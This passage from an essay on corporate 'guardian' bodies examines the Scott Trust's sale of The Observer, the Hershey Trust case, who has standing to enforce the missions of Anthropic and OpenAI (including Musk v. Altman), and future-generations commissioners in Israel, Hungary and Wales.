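John Scott, whose family owned the Manchester Guardian, gave the paper to a trust in 1936, partly because inheritance tax might have forced a sale. Because English law limits how long such a private trust can last, the trustees moved its assets in 2008 to a company, Scott Trust Limited, which has no end date. The company's central purpose is to secure the financial and editorial independence of The Guardian "in perpetuity". It cannot pay dividends, and if it closes, its assets must go to a body with similar aims.

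The change removed the end date, but it replaced trust law with company law. The members of an English company can normally alter its constitution by a three-quarters vote, unless the constitution makes that harder. The Guardian's protection therefore depends on how well the lawyers drafted the company's constitution in 2008, and on who runs the company now.

The members of the trust's board choose their own successors. They also appoint The Guardian's editor-in-chief, who then sits on their board and on the board of Guardian Media Group, the business the trust owns. The journalists elect one more member of the trust's board. The editor helps oversee a company that he or she also helps run, but the trust's board does gain two members who see the newsroom every day.

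Managers have influenced who leads the trust. Alan Rusbridger, who edited The Guardian for 20 years, was due to become its chair in 2016. He withdrew after his successor as editor, Katharine Viner, and the group's chief executive, David Pemsel, made clear that they wanted somebody else. Their objection was reasonable, because the group was losing money and cutting jobs after an expansion that Rusbridger had led, and as chair he might have defended his own decisions. It is much like the objection to Sørensen at Novo. Even so, two senior managers kept out the person their overseer had chosen as its chair.

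The trust's most disputed decision was to approve the sale of The Observer, a Sunday paper that the group had bought in 1993. In September 2024 the group said it was negotiating to sell the paper to Tortoise Media, a small news company co-founded by James Harding, the editor who had left The Times in 2012. Journalists at both papers voted by 93% to strike, and stopped work for four days in December. The trust approved the sale in principle on 6 December, between the two halves of the strike, and the sale was completed the following April. The trust kept a 9% stake in Tortoise and invested £5 million in it.

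Staff called the sale a betrayal of the trust's commitment to The Observer and doubted that a young company without steady profits could support a national newspaper. Managers replied that Tortoise would invest in The Observer while The Guardian concentrated on its digital and international readers. At a return of 4% above inflation, the trust's endowment of about £1.3 billion could pay out about £52 million a year indefinitely, so a shortage of cash did not force the sale.

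The trust could still argue that it was doing its job, because its purpose names The Guardian and not The Observer. The sale may have served that purpose well. But nobody outside the trust had to agree to it, whereas Murdoch needed the independent directors' consent when he wanted to transfer the titles of The Times in 1982. The trust was both The Observer's guardian and its seller, so the paper's readers and journalists had no one to appeal to. They now depend on the buyer's promises, although the trust, as a 9% shareholder, has more influence than most sellers over whether the buyer keeps them.

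### What a controlling stake leaves open

If a guardian controls the votes, no chief executive or investor can dismiss it or amend its powers. Its income is also much safer than an annual grant from the company. Novo Nordisk paid a dividend of DKK 11.70 a share for 2025, so a 28% holding earned roughly DKK 14.6 billion, or more than $2 billion. Meta's Oversight Board had to negotiate for a small fraction of that. A guardian's dividends still depend on the company's success, as the OpenAI Foundation's money does, but managers cannot easily withhold them from the owner that elects their board.

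Shared directors are the easiest of the remaining problems to fix, and the research on managerial distance suggests that separating the boards does not reduce profits. However, a foundation with nobody on the company's board learns of trouble later, and the Novo foundation complained in 2025 that the company had reacted too slowly. Sharing one or two directors, but not the chair of either board, may be a sensible compromise.

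The foundation's purpose is a harder problem. Thomsen and colleagues define industrial foundations as institutions whose most important goal is to preserve a company. Such a foundation is following its purpose when it puts the firm's survival first. That is good for employees and customers who rely on the firm, and it may be good for future ones. It gives much less protection to people whom the firm's products might injure, because paying for their safety could threaten the firm. Even a foundation with a broader purpose may come to put the firm first, since it cannot fund any of its good works if the company fails. A founder who wants to protect outsiders should therefore state in the charter which purpose takes priority, and that the foundation may let the company lose money, or even close, to prevent serious harm.

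A foundation also has no owners or members to correct it. If the Novo foundation had been wrong about the American market, the investors who owned 72% of the company could have sold their shares or complained, but could not have voted the foundation's directors out. The Observer's staff went on strike and still lost. Investors can at least see from the share price that something has gone wrong. Absent parties have no such signal, and a self-perpetuating board can neglect them for decades unless a state supervisor or a court steps in.

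## Who can enforce a guardian's powers when those it protects cannot?

A court can correct a guardian body only if somebody with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, sues. A claimant without standing loses however strong the case is. Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost most of their lawsuit for lack of standing in August 2026, before the court had considered whether the brand's owners broke their promises. Absent parties are worse off than those directors because many will never know they had a grievance.

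### Why absent parties rarely get to court

American federal courts require a claimant to have suffered a concrete harm, or to face one soon, that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Someone who complains that a company has neglected humanity has the same grievance as everyone else, and judges usually leave such grievances to legislators. Future people can't hire a lawyer, and nobody can say which of them a decision will hurt.

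Courts have occasionally made exceptions. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of future generations. But the children relied on a constitutional right to a healthy environment, which they could enforce against their government. A company's statement of purpose gives outsiders no such right.

The law therefore relies on substitutes, who have their own reasons to sue or stay out of it.

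| Who can act | Against what | What they gain | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders above a threshold | A Delaware public benefit corporation | Rarely any money | Legal costs, and their share of any profit the company gives up |
| A named enforcer | A purpose trust | Usually a fee | The goodwill of whoever appointed them |
| A state attorney general | A charity | Public credit, and perhaps votes | Staff time and a fight with a large local employer |
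| A donor, in some states | A charity | No money back in most cases | Legal costs and doubts about their motives |
| A public supervisor, such as Denmark's foundation authority | A charity or foundation | Little | Its budget and political support |

Shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of its shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. Delaware normally sets no minimum holding for shareholders who sue on a company's behalf, according to Open Casebook.

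Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made standing to sue much cheaper. Two per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $30 billion, and now $2 million of stock is enough. Small shareholders would also lose less money if their suit succeeded. If enforcing the public purpose cost Anthropic $10 billion, a shareholder with 2% would lose $200 million, but one with $2 million of stock would lose only about $13,000. Campaigners could pool their money to buy standing, though their legal bills would be far higher than $13,000. They would have to buy early, because FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367* keeps the usual conditions for such suits, including owning shares when the directors make the disputed decision.

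OpenAI is still unlisted, so a claimant needs about $17 billion of stock to sue at the company's valuation of $852 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is the large shareholder with the best reason to sue, but the defendants would be the company's directors, who also make up most of the Foundation's board.

A purpose trust exists to achieve an aim instead of benefiting named people. Since it has no beneficiaries to take the trustees to court, its founding document can name an enforcer who can. Jersey, a popular place to set up such trusts, doesn't let a trustee also serve as the enforcer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. The company's outside lawyers wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement gave the right to enforce it to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Both might sue if the trust were too strict,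 but they have little reason to sue if it becomes too lenient.

Attorneys general are the most powerful of these substitutes, because they can sue a charity on the public's behalf without having been harmed themselves. But most American attorneys general are elected politicians who answer to present-day voters.

### Pennsylvania and the Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left most of his fortune to a trust for a boarding school for orphans in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the school served about 1,200 poor children, and its trust held about 31% of the shares in Hershey Foods and 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in this one company, which is a serious risk for any charity. In July, news broke that the trustees wanted to sell the trust's stake.

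The town depended on the company, and residents, workers and former pupils campaigned to stop the sale. Mike Fisher, the attorney general, was running for governor that November. He asked the county's Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts, to block the deal, although the trustees said his office had earlier encouraged them to diversify. Fisher argued mainly that the sale would harm the community. On 4 September Judge Warren Morgan issued a preliminary injunction. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10–7 to reject an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum company. An appeal court upheld the injunction the same week.

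Neither court decided that a sale would be unlawful. A preliminary injunction only keeps things as they are until a full hearing, and the trustees abandoned the sale before one took place. Fisher then lost the election, and the state legislature passed a law requiring trustees in this position to warn the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before giving up control.

Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated the cost in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65 when the trustees abandoned it. After allowing for movements in the wider market, Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust bore about $850 million of that loss, or roughly $700,000 for each child at the school. They blamed the attorney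 general for putting the interests of local voters ahead of those of the charity's beneficiaries.

This criticism is largely right about whose interests came first, but the harm to the children is less clear. The school already had more income than it was spending, and in 1999 its trustees had asked a court for permission to use the surplus elsewhere. Hershey's shares also did well in the twenty years after 2002, so the trust may have lost little by keeping them, although nobody could have known that at the time. The estimate leaves out what the town would have lost if a new owner had closed factories.

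The case shows that an attorney general can stop a guardian quickly, as Fisher did in less than two months. It gives less reason to expect that an attorney general will protect absent parties. Hershey's residents could vote for governor, but most of the school's pupils were too young to vote, and its future pupils could neither vote nor object publicly.

Former pupils later found that they could not take over the attorney general's role. In 2002 the attorney general's office agreed reforms with the trust, including rules on conflicts of interest, but a year later it agreed to loosen them. The school's alumni association sued to restore the original terms. In 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that the association had no standing, however sincere its concern, because it had neither gained nor lost anything under the agreement. If an attorney general accepts terms that are too weak, there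 may be nobody else with standing to challenge them.

### Who was allowed to sue OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to object when California and Delaware settled with OpenAI in October 2025. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, given it about $38 million, and later started a rival company. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, as saying the states could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". OpenAI answered that Musk was trying to "usurp" the states' authority, according to Swift's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* (2025).

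Musk had been suing in federal court since August 2024 and had tried two ways of getting standing. The first was to become a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name. California's attorney general denied that status to Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

The second way was to sue as a donor. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, indicated that this claim depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. If they had, she was inclined to stop the company from leaving the nonprofit's control. If they hadn't, Musk had no standing. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told the magazine that a donor without a binding contract can no more control a nonprofit's choices than a parent can choose a grown child's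 career.

Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial in January 2026. Her reasoning, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, traces how California widened the right to enforce a charitable trust:

1. Until 1964, only the attorney general could do it.
2. That year, in *Holt*, the state's Supreme Court let a charity's own trustees sue. It saw no reason against "supplementing the Attorney General's power", partly because one office could not watch every charity. It still wanted to protect charities from lawsuits by the general public.
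3. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery but had not appointed anyone qualified.
4. The current *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that California courts often follow, says that whoever creates a charitable trust may enforce it.

OpenAI objected that Musk had given most of the money through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money but can advise the fund where to send it. The judge held that Musk still had standing, because the funds had followed his advice and a contrary rule would leave many charitable gifts with no one to enforce them.

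The judge left the question of whether a trust existed for trial. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he gave the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, told the jury the money came without conditions.

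### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

In May 2026, a jury considered Elon Musk's claims that OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

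The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

Musk had three years to bring the trust claim, so it mattered whether he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. He said the breach was not complete, or at least that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI pointed to 2019, when it set up the for-profit company.

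The evidence for an early date was strong. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

But OpenAI did change gradually, and some important facts were not public. In 2019 it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit company. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or about the profit cap, which an OpenAI witness put at more than $250 billion. Microsoft could earn up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to $60 billion on its 2023 investment. The second limit was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would take it past $370 billion in ten years.

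A deadline for suing works badly against gradual erosion. After the first small step, a donor may have no unlawful act to sue over, and by the time the pattern is obvious, it may be too late to sue. Deadlines are still useful because employees and investors need to know that nobody will undo a company's structure years after they joined. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so the state could have brought a similar claim when Musk no longer could.

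Musk said he would appeal because the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Later in May, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second trial on his antitrust claims (Swift, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, 2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts rarely overturn a finding about what somebody knew and when.

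Musk was an odd person to protect a charity. In April OpenAI had asked both attorneys general to investigate him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that he had tried to take control of the nonprofit "for his personal gain". He was also a competitor, and a competitor may seek remedies that hurt the company more than they help its purpose. But few people without a commercial motive could have paid for the case, and any money OpenAI and Microsoft had to give up would have gone to the nonprofit.

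An enforcer who loses a lawsuit can still reveal information that a guardian has not made public. The lawsuit made OpenAI's leaders, including Zico Kolter and Bret Taylor, answer questions in public about the nonprofit's oversight. The court also obtained Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk.

### Public guardians for future generations

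Some countries have appointed an official within government to speak for future generations. These officials don't need a court's permission to speak, but they usually oversee the politicians who can abolish their post.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and gave a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, a five-year term. Shoham could demand information from ministries and give an opinion on bills in most areas other than defence and foreign affairs. Because he was entitled to enough time to prepare his opinion, he could threaten to delay a bill. Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, they appointed no successor, and they later repealed the law. The commission had begun as a politician's initiative and had no large public movement to defend it.

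Hungary's commissioner had stronger powers and better organised supporters. Environmental campaigners had spent years asking for the post before parliament created it in 2007. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in 2008. He could investigate complaints, tell a polluter to stop, join court cases and ask for the suspension of official permits. He opposed a NATO radar station on a hill above the city of Pécs and a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj wine region, and neither went ahead as planned. In 2010 the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority, enough to write a new constitution. In January 2012 it merged the separate ombudsmen into one office. Fülöp became a deputy there and needed the chief ombudsman to act for him. He resigned later that year.

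Fidesz reorganised all the ombudsmen's offices, so Fülöp's conflicts may not have been why his was included. The same reform ended the term of the data protection commissioner, András Jóri. European Union law requires member states to have an independent data protection authority, so the European Commission could sue, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken the law. Jóri got an apology and compensation but did not get his job back. No EU law required a guardian for future generations, so nobody could bring the same case for Fülöp.

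Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner in a 2015 law. Ministers choose and fund the commissioner, who serves one seven-year term. The commissioner can review how public bodies plan for the long term and make recommendations, which those bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to. But the commissioner can't block a decision or fine anyone. The courts have not enforced the law either. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let parents use it to challenge a school closure, calling its central duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

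The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, still opposed the government over a motorway around Newport that ministers had planned for years. In 2019 the first minister cancelled it, citing its cost and environmental damage. Her opposition may have helped, but the cost alone might have been enough to stop it. Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023.

| | Strongest power | Conflict | Public support | Result |
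|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Delaying bills | Legislators resented the interference and cost | Little organised support | No second commissioner |
| Hungary | Going to court and seeking to suspend permits | Radar station and power station | Environmental groups | Reduced to a deputy in 2012 |
| Wales | Recommendations that need an answer | Newport motorway | Consultation before the law | Second commissioner in office |

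The Welsh commissioner, the weakest of the three, has lasted longest. Politicians probably have less reason to abolish an official they can overrule, but three cases are too few to establish this. Labour, which created the Welsh post, also led the government for the post's first ten years, so the commissioner, unlike Fülöp, did not face a hostile new majority in that time.

These cases apply only partly to companies. A parliament can usually repeal its own laws, and no court will make it keep a promise to future people unless a constitution or treaty requires it to. A company can bind itself more firmly, because a charter, contract or trust can give a guardian rights that shareholders cannot remove alone, and outside courts will enforce those rights if somebody has standing. Israel's commission is therefore a fair comparison for a guardian that managers or owners can abolish by themselves,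 but a poor one for the OpenAI Foundation, whose powers cannot be cut without its written consent.

The incentives of executives and legislators are more alike than the laws that apply to them. Executives resent delay as much as legislators do, and a guardian that never inconveniences them may survive for that reason alone. Politicians who weaken a popular guardian risk losing votes, while managers answer to investors who may welcome its removal.

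A guardian can also end without a vote to abolish it, as Israel's commission did when the Knesset left the post empty. A company that controls appointments to its guardian could do the same, unless the old member stays until a successor arrives or someone outside the company can fill the seat.
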